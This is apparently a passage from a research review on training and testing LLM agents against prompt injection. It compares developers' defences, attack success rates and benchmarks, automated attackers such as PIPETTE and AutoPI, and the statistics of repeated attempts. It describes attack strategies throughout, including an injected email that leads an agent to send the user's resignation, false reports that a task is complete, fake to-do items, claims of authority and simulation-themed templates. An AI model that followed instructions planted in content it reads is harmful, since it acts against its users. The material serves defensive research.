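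Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 also differ in many ways besides adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater capability made fluent attacks more effective, since models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. If so, the table understates the training's benefit. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when it launched, so a large loss of general ability is unlikely, but a small loss could easily fail to show in a leaderboard score.

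Old attacks can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

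Adding the warning at test time was much more effective than training alone. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5 with it. The training was in effect meant to make Gemini behave as if the warning were always present, but it failed against TAP. A permanent warning isn't a complete solution either, because users sometimes want the model to share private information, for instance to fill in a form. Shi and colleagues conclude that a product needs defences at several levels as well as adversarial training.

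### The Atlas browser agent

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a method very similar to the later GPT-Red. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting a final version. It has an advantage over real attackers because OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outside users.

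In one attack it found, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. The trained attacker can cause failures that take tens or hundreds of steps, and OpenAI says it found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

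OpenAI repeatedly trains updated agents against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently work. By December 2025 it had given all Atlas users an agent trained on newly discovered attacks. OpenAI can also respond to a new attack by changing its monitoring or the agent's standing instructions, and it plans to add techniques used by real attackers to the same process.

The post provides evidence that the search finds serious failures, but not that the training repairs them, because it gives no robustness figures. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

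### Anthropic's training of Claude

Anthropic described a similar use of reinforcement learning when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. During training, Claude encounters prompt injections in simulated web pages and is rewarded for recognising them and refusing to comply. Separately, classifiers scan untrusted content and human red-teamers look for new attacks. Anthropic said at the time that people consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red later beat human red-teamers, but the scenarios and goals in that test were fixed, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's claim.

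Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that combines known techniques and has 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 per cent against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8 and 1.9 per cent.

By 2026 this kind of test had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the original evaluation succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic therefore switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Of the new attacks that reached the model, 17.6 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 3.8 per cent against Opus 5 under the same condition. With the latest safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent succeeded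 against Fable 5.

The safeguards from November 2025 were much less effective against the new attacks. In the earlier test they had reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, but in the new test the strongest safeguards of that time reduced it only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent. Differences in the tests' settings and grading could explain some of this, but the most likely reason is that the older classifiers had learned to recognise older attacks.

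Anthropic now adds each successful attack from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. A growing library can preserve old attacks that a single batch from the latest attacker may lack, so it should help preserve earlier fixes.

### Different developers' models under the same attacks

Developers' own success rates are not directly comparable, because each company chose its own attacks, tasks and way of counting. A shared benchmark allows comparison, and according to TechFeed, Anthropic built one with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It contains 1,130 injections, chosen because they work across many cases, and 28 scenarios that involve coding, tool use and operating a computer. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models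 had almost reached the maximum score.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on this benchmark for its own models and OpenAI's. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures for the OpenAI models. The table lists these figures alongside OpenAI's own results for indirect injections. All figures are attack success rates in per cent, and a dash means the sources used here give no figure.

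| Model | Shared benchmark, 1 attempt | Shared benchmark, 15 attempts | OpenAI's own test, average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9 | 2.94 |

GPT-5.6 Sol does hardly better than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI's tests showed steady improvement with each release. The order of the three GPT-5.6 variants is also reversed, with Luna the most robust in OpenAI's test but by far the least robust here. This may be because all three variants learned to resist attacks in GPT-Red's style, while resistance to other attacks depends more on general ability, which the smaller variants have less of.

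Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, helped build the benchmark. It also trains Claude on attacks from outside red-teamers, some of which may resemble those in the benchmark. Claude's lead could therefore be larger here than on unfamiliar attacks. That would not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 score nearly the same, since both are OpenAI models and were given the same test.

Repeated attempts help an attacker a great deal, but less than the success rate for a single attempt would suggest. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20 per cent with 15. If the attempts had been independent, 15 would have succeeded 38 per cent of the time, so some cases must be much easier to break than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test that showed the same pattern. Attacks on Opus 4.5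 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Independent attempts at the initial rate would have reached 99 per cent after 100.

A low score on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of how a model will perform against an attacker that can adapt. Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5 per cent of single attempts in the shared benchmark. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reports that an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded against it on 7.03 per cent of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09 per cent with additional safeguards.

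## Variety of attacks in the training data

GPT-5.6 Luna may have done poorly on the shared benchmark because it learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack and little else. Even training on thousands of successful attacks can have this effect if most of them work the same way.

### Strategy and wording

An *attack strategy* is the way a text gets the model to act on it, as distinct from the words it uses. For example, an agent looking up a price might read a web page that says the lookup has finished and the next step is a bank transfer. Another agent, booking a meeting, might read an email that says the meeting is booked and the quarterly report should now go to an outside auditor. The two texts share almost no words, but they use the same strategy of claiming that the user's task is over and presenting the attacker's task as the next step.

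Two texts with similar wording can also use different strategies. Another email might name the same report and auditor but present the forwarding as an open item on the agent's to-do list. The order then looks like part of the user's task, and the email doesn't claim that anything has finished. A defender that had learned only to reject false reports of completion might still follow the order.

### Why rewarding success leads to mode collapse

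Suppose an attacker uses these two strategies equally often. False reports of completion succeed 60 per cent of the time and to-do items 30 per cent, so the average success rate is 45 per cent. GRPO compares each attack with the average of its group, so it tends to make false reports more likely and to-do items less likely. As false reports become more common, the average rises towards 60 per cent and to-do items fall further below it. Eventually the attacker hardly ever writes to-do items, so the defender no longer trains on them, even though they would still succeed 30 per cent of the time.

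Developers have tried to prevent this by rewarding differences between attacks. One version of RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, is rewarded for attacks that share few short sequences of words. Another is rewarded for distance between the attacks' embeddings, which here are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text. PISmith, the attacker used earlier to test SecOPD, is rewarded for high *token entropy*, which means spreading its probability over many possible next tokens.

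An attacker can score well on all three measures by rephrasing the same attack. Synonyms reduce word overlap, and an attacker that chooses freely among them has high token entropy. The embedding of a whole attack depends heavily on details such as email addresses and account numbers, so changing them can make an old strategy look new. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker satisfied its variety rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith also cuts its entropy reward once attacks succeed often enough, so the attacker is rewarded less for exploring after it finds a strategy that works.

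### A larger collection and a weaker defence

In *PIPETTE*, published in November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether the attacker that finds more attacks also supplies better training data. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith for 250 steps each on 560 pairs of a user task and an injected task. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of the pairs at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were close, at 27.3 and 25.2 per cent.

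They then trained each model on each collection, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and attacked the trained models on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo. None of the three test attacks appeared in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating turns in a chat. The other two, TAP and genetic search, used about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the worst-case ASR, the highest of the three rates, in per cent. The last column is for attacks from PIPETTE's own attacker.

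| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first difference is large. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other settings the collections differ by one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The training method mattered more than the choice between these two attackers. On PISmith's attacks, supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B's worst-case rate from 47.5 to 12.5 per cent.

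The 40 pairs are also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose pairs on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore do not estimate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks. The experiment is good evidence that, at least for small models, a larger collection of successful attacks need not give a better defence, but it is weak evidence that the extra attacks did any harm.

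### Varying the attacker's goals

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make attacks more varied by splitting the work into two steps. They first generated a diverse set of goals, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write effective and varied attacks for those goals (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*).

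Separate goals prevent the attacker from producing the same easy failure every time, but the attacker can still use the same strategy for different goals. For example, a false report of completion can introduce either a bank transfer or a file deletion. The second step therefore needs its own measure of variety. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that OpenAI based its measure of attack style on embeddings.

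### PIPETTE's strategy dictionary

PIPETTE instead compares descriptions of how attacks work. Its attacker trains by reinforcement learning, with a variety reward that takes four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and writes one or more records of its strategies. Each record has a name, the relevant passage, and an explanation that leaves out details of the particular task.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers, $x_j$.
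3. A procedure called sparse dictionary learning finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to approximate these explanations.
4. The attacker earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the basic strategies do not explain.

If the columns of $X$ are the explanations and the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, the third step solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1},$$

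with the length of each column of $D$ limited to 1. The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each basic strategy goes into each explanation. The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $\Gamma$, which encourages the procedure to use only a few basic strategies per explanation. Near-duplicate records can then share a basic strategy, while an attack that combines two strategies can use both. A language model names each basic strategy from the records that best reconstruct it.

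For a new attack, the same kind of calculation picks out the five basic strategies most relevant to its explanation. A grader model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the way the attack works. Rescaling this rating to run from 0 to 1 gives the *explainability score* $E$, and the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=v\,(1-E),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

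The grader gives each essential part of a strategy a weight of 2 and each minor part a weight of 1. Suppose a strategy has two essential parts and one minor part. If the dictionary covers only the two essential parts, it covers $4/5$ of the weight. This gives a rating of 3 on the grader's scale, so $E=0.5$ and a successful attack earns an extra 0.5. If the dictionary instead lacks one essential part, it covers $3/5$ of the weight, which gives a rating of 2. The grader then deducts a point for the missing essential part, which lowers the rating to 1, so $E=0$ and a successful attack earns the full extra reward.

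This reward can keep the attacker learning when success alone no longer distinguishes its attacks. Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, five with a familiar strategy ($E=1$) and one with a new strategy ($E=0$). The advantages for success are all zero. PIPETTE normalises each reward separately, so the attack with the new strategy gets an advantage of 2.24 for variety and the other five get −0.45 each. These advantages count at half weight but still make the attacker more likely to use the new strategy.

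The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it indefinitely. PIPETTE rebuilds it every 25 steps from the old records and the new records that scored below 0.5. Keeping the old records prevents the attacker from earning the variety reward again by returning to a strategy it had dropped.

He and colleagues used the same score to test their explanation of the earlier results. For successive points in training, they built a dictionary from each attacker's successes up to that point and measured how well it explained ChatInject attacks. With RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. With PISmith, it stopped rising after the first two dictionaries. With PIPETTE's attacker, it eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models, respectively. One would expect these results if RL-Hammer and PISmith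 kept reusing a few strategies, although nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgements.

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings, but variety may not explain the whole improvement. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 task pairs per step, compared with four for each of the others, over the same number of steps. It also produced the largest collections, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-3.1-8B.

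### How PIPETTE trains the agent

The agent first learns from 384 of its own demonstrations to check, before acting, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's task. It may use facts from tool output for that task, but it may not take on a new task from it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's, and adds a smaller reward when a judge finds both checks in its reasoning. A quarter of the training tasks contain no attack.

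An additional reward applies to individual tokens. The trainer knows which text is the injection, so it can write a note $z^+$ that quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it, and a matching note $z^-$ that tells the agent to obey it. The agent writes its output without either note. The trainer then uses the same model to calculate how probable each token $y_j$ would have been with each note:

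$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid h',z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid h',z^-,y_{<j})}.$$

Here $h'$ is the attacked input. Suppose the agent begins its call to the attacker's chosen tool with a token whose probability is 0.02 under the first note and 0.8 under the second. The score is $\log0.025=-3.7$, which makes the token less likely. A token with the same probability under both notes scores zero. Training subtracts the batch average from these scores, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the advantage for the whole attempt.

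SecOPD, by contrast, compares the agent with a model that cannot see the injection. Both of PIPETTE's notes leave the injection in place, so the agent can learn to recognise it while still using the surrounding information. The next table gives the percentage of 97 unattacked AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed.

| Training and source of attacks | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9 | 40.2 |
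| Supervised fine-tuning, RL-Hammer | 49.5 | 15.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, PISmith | 53.6 | 16.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, PIPETTE | 58.8 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer | 54.6 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, PISmith | 60.8 | 25.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, PIPETTE | 59.8 | 35.1 |
| PIPETTE's attacks and full training method | 65.0 | 41.2 |

Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks with supervised fine-tuning remained more useful than those trained on either of the other collections, so their low attack success rates did not come from a greater loss of ordinary ability. The full method completed three more tasks than the original Qwen3-4B and one more than the original Llama. These differences are too small to show an improvement, but neither model shows the large losses seen elsewhere in the table. On Qwen3-4B, adding the token score raised completion from 60.8 to 65.0 per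 cent, a gain of four tasks.

### PIPETTE under static and adaptive attack

Across five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, PIPETTE reduced the average ASR from 33.3 to 0.5 per cent on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5 to 0.4 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rates after training were 0.7 and 0.5 per cent. However, results on fixed attacks hardly distinguish PIPETTE from other trained defences. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD also had average rates below 1 per cent on both benchmarks, each on the model it was released for.

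Adaptive attacks produce larger differences. The table gives results in per cent for the same 40 task pairs. The last column is the share of user tasks completed under genetic search, measured on the successful attack or, if none succeeded, on the best attempt.

| Model and defence | TAP succeeds | Genetic search succeeds | User task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
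| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instruction hierarchy only | 50.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |

The change is most striking on GPT-OSS-20B, where genetic search went from breaking 37 of the 40 pairs to four. The Llama results are less informative, since the search broke only seven pairs on the undefended model. All the attacks came from a 4-billion-parameter model, and a stronger attacker or a larger budget might succeed more often. The table also doesn't isolate the benefit of variety, because PIPETTE differs from Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD in its training method as well as its attacks.

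PIPETTE makes only one pass, in which the attacker trains against the original model and the defender then trains on the attacks this produces. The search therefore cannot find weaknesses that appear only after hardening. He et al. suspect that a new attacker trained against the hardened model might succeed too rarely to learn. Self-play systems face the same difficulty when the defender gets too far ahead.

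### AutoPI and a fixed catalogue of techniques

PIPETTE builds its dictionary from the attacks it finds. AutoPI, the attacker built by Damianakis and Psounis, instead starts from an existing catalogue with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique, then uses a judge's diagnosis to rewrite those that fail. *Coverage* is the share of the catalogue's entries with at least one successful attack. AutoPI can also skip the catalogue and keep rewriting a single strong attack.

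The researchers tested AutoPI against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo and compared it with two attackers that train before the test. PIMiner builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill uses reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. For the success rates in the table, all attackers had the same limit on computation, including training. For the two trained attackers, the coverage counts come from longer runs.

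| Attacker | Scenarios broken (%) | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one strong attack | 68.2 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full catalogue | 42.9 | 31 | 78 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the catalogue search but used far fewer techniques. More than 99 per cent of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority. AutoPI's two versions show the same trade-off, although they use the same language model to write attacks. An attacker's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how varied the training data it produces will be. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on any of these attacks, so their experiment does not show whether training on a wider range of techniques makes a model more robust.

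### Evidence that coverage improves robustness

Damianakis and Psounis rely on earlier work for that link. The most relevant is *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026), whose dictionary of jailbreak skills PIPETTE adapted. Damianakis and Psounis report that, in that work, robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training set covered more attack skills, even when the set stayed the same size. Because the size was fixed, the improvement cannot be due to more training examples, a possibility the PIPETTE comparison could not rule out.

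Another of their citations gives weaker support than it appears to. They write that adding generated attacks that clustered on two templates raised the ASR of an unseen attack family from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The figures come from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an earlier study by the PIPETTE team, and concern only one of five unseen families. The starting figure matches the rate that He and colleagues later gave for the undefended model, so the comparison is between training and no training and cannot isolate the effect of adding the generated attacks. The training did not reduce the model's vulnerability to that family, and may have slightly increased it, but it lowered the average rate across all five from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent.

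He and colleagues' earlier study also tests more directly whether rewarding variety helps. The researchers divided an attacker's training into 50-step phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. With the variety reward, the ASR of ChatInject fell from 50 per cent for the first defender to 20 per cent for the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20 to 25 per cent. The trends favour the reward, but the final defenders differ by only five percentage points. The first defender was also much worse with the reward than without it, even though the attacks it trained on were slightly more novel, as measured by how poorly a fixed dictionary of known strategies explained them.

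Developers of commercial models have also reported problems with narrow training data. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders partly because its attacks became repetitive against a single one. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4, in which Google describes rewarding its attacker for new manipulation techniques and not for new wordings. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which they also cite, early versions trained to recognise injections in tool results became *more* likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the conversation.

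### Does the catalogue determine the result?

Every measure of variety depends on a rule for when two strategies count as different, and the choice of rule can change the ranking of attackers. Climbing the Hill, PIMiner and AutoPI's catalogue search all cover all six classes, and AutoPI leads only at the finer levels. AutoPI also has an advantage in this comparison because the catalogue that guides its attacks is the one used to score them.

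Damianakis and Psounis checked for this circularity in several ways. Models labelled each attack from its text, with no information about which attacker wrote it or which technique it was meant to use. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI still covered the most techniques, an average of 22.9 compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. By embedding distance, which does not use the catalogue, AutoPI's and PIMiner's attacks were about equally varied under one embedding model, and PIMiner's were more varied under another. On scenarios that a standard fixed attack had not already broken, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied under both models.

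On a smaller benchmark with eight successful attacks from each attacker, the order was reversed, and PIMiner's attacks covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's 8.8. PIMiner combines about five techniques in each attack, while AutoPI usually uses fewer than two. In a small sample, counting techniques therefore favours an attacker that combines them. It is unclear which attacker's output would train a better defender, since a model may need to see techniques both separately and together.

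A catalogue also cannot measure differences that it leaves out. AutoPI's covers how the injected text is constructed and, by design, excludes the attacker's goal and the place where the text appears. A training set that covered all 132 sub-techniques in tool results but contained no attacks in pasted text would have perfect coverage and still leave the gap that Anthropic found. This catalogue also would not count the variety of goals in OpenAI's 2024 method.

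PIPETTE's learned dictionary can add strategies that no person listed in advance, but only if its attacker finds them and its language model describes them correctly. The best evidence for PIPETTE therefore comes from the tests with TAP and genetic search, which do not use the dictionary to choose or score their attacks. If training on a collection of attacks lowers the success rates of these two methods, the collection has helped the defender, regardless of how its strategies are counted. The dictionary is still useful for directing the attacker's search, even if its score is an unreliable measure of how much a defender will learn.

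## What robustness to training attacks does and does not show

PIPETTE's defenders resisted attacks from two searches that had supplied none of their training data, but a more persistent attacker might still have succeeded. How strongly a low attack success rate is evidence of robustness depends on where the attacks came from, how many attempts the attacker made, and whether the attacker could learn from failures.

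### Four claims

A developer who reports a low ASR may be making any of four claims, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The model resists these attacks | Replay the training attacks |
| It resists new attacks of the same kind | Fresh attacks from the same attacker or method, kept out of training |
| It resists new kinds of attack | Attacks from methods or strategies that the training data left out |
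| It resists an attacker who adapts to it | People or a search procedure attacking the finished model, with a stated budget |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The version of Qwen3.6-27B trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe withstood most fixed attacks, but an attacker trained against the finished model nearly always succeeded. GPT-5.6's low ASR for direct injections is evidence only that it resists new attacks of a familiar kind, because GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and the test attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the published defences they tested, including some whose reported ASR had been close to zero.

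A finite test can show only that a particular attacker failed within a particular budget, not that a model resists every adaptive attacker. A model that passes one test may still fail another, since an automated search may miss an attack that a person wrote years ago.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, measured how much harder adversarial training makes an attacker's work. They chose a simple criterion, that a language model continuing a story must not injure any character. The model reads three sentences and writes the next one, which a separate classifier scores. The system discards any sentence that scores above a threshold, so a failure is an injury that the classifier misses.

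The researchers trained the first classifier on labelled fan fiction, then added attacks in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers removed an ordinary example for every attack they added, so the later classifiers could not improve just from having more data.

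Contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find an attack on the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The times without the tool come from a smaller experiment, in which the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is 1.5 to 3.5 times.

Writing a successful attack with the tool took longer after each round, including the two rounds before the training data contained any attacks written with the tool. Training on attacks written without the tool therefore gave some robustness to attacks written with it. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks written against its predecessors. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its remaining failures were already present in those classifiers, and training had caused few of them.

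However, an attacker who needed only one success had to spend just 13 more minutes. The contractors' successful attacks became milder. In the worst of ten against the original classifier, a character exclaimed that another's injured hand was his only one, while the worst of ten against the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died. But the researchers found more blatant injuries when they attacked the final classifier themselves with the same tool, partly because they used different tricks. The contractors' results were therefore an underestimate of what a skilled attacker could do.

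Adversarial training did not measurably change how often the classifiers missed injuries in ordinary stories. Among 100,033 continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of them. The miss rate was so low to begin with that the test was far too small to detect an improvement. Much of the classifiers' reliability came from the strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can propose another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones, but an email assistant that rejected a quarter of its user's legitimate requests would be of little use.

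### A public contest in indirect injection

The Redwood contractors attacked one small classifier. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let 464 people attack 13 large models in a public competition with 40,000 dollars in prizes. Each of the 41 scenarios put an agent in the middle of a task, such as sorting email or fixing code, and let the attacker insert text in one place. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took that action and gave the user no sign of it.

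Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. Every model failed sometimes. The attack success rate was 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 for Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 for Haiku 4.5, 4.8 for Kimi K2 and 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT models had low rates. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, including a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign, despite its training against injections.

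These rates would be higher if an attack did not have to be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply hid the attack in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1 to 3 per cent. On the other hand, real attackers seldom see the whole conversation or know the names of the agent's tools, and the organisers switched off any filters around the models. Most models also ran with their reasoning mode off.

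Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by replaying 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time against Qwen3 VL, 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 per cent against Opus 4.5. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model's resistance to attacks that broke a weak one is therefore very little evidence that it is robust.

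### Model size and the attacker's ability

In the competition, a model's general ability was only weakly related to how hard it was to fool. The correlation between a model's ASR and its score on a test of graduate-level science was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the science test, but one failed nearly twice as often as the other. Within the Claude family, larger models did better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

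Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the effect of size more systematically by attacking a wide range of models on classification tasks such as spam detection. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. During adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example but needed more computation to reach the same robustness. Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. For every model in the study, extra computation helped the attacker more than the defender, although the trend suggested that the defender might gain the advantage with much larger models.

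Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A low ASR against a small attacker may therefore reflect the gap in ability between the two models and be only weak evidence about the defence. This concern applies to PIPETTE's tests on Qwen3.6-27B, where the attacker was less capable than the target.

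### Repeated attempts

An attacker rarely stops after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 4% | 56% | 98% | nearly 100% |

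The top row uses GPT-5.6's rate for direct injections, and the bottom row uses the upper limit that OpenAI gave for GPT-Red's new attacks on that model in the competition scenarios. If the formula applied, even a rate of 0.05 per cent would give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding.

By the same formula, a model that fails 0.3 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Passing all 1,000 therefore does not rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, and at that rate there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attacks would succeed.

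Real attempts are not independent, because some cases are much easier to break than others, as in the shared benchmark. Suppose the average success rate is 4 per cent because one case in ten can be broken 40 per cent of the time and the other nine cannot be broken at all. After 20 attempts on a randomly chosen case, the chance of success is about 10 per cent, rather than the 56 per cent expected if attempts were independent. The competition had this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. At an average success rate of 0.5 per cent, independent and evenly spread attempts should have broken about 30 scenarios, but participants broke only 13. They did not spread their attempts evenly, which could explain part of the difference.

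Learning has the opposite effect, which is why revised attacks did better than independent ones in Wallace and colleagues' experiment. People also reuse attacks that work. In the competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation. This template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For several models, successes came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy and were reusing it elsewhere.

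An attacker's chances can rise sharply after the first success. One in 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but when the organisers reran attacks that had already succeeded on a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time. At 50 per cent per run, five repeats would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one more success. The average ASR over all attempts does not separate finding an attack from reusing one.

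### Two theoretical results about longer attacks

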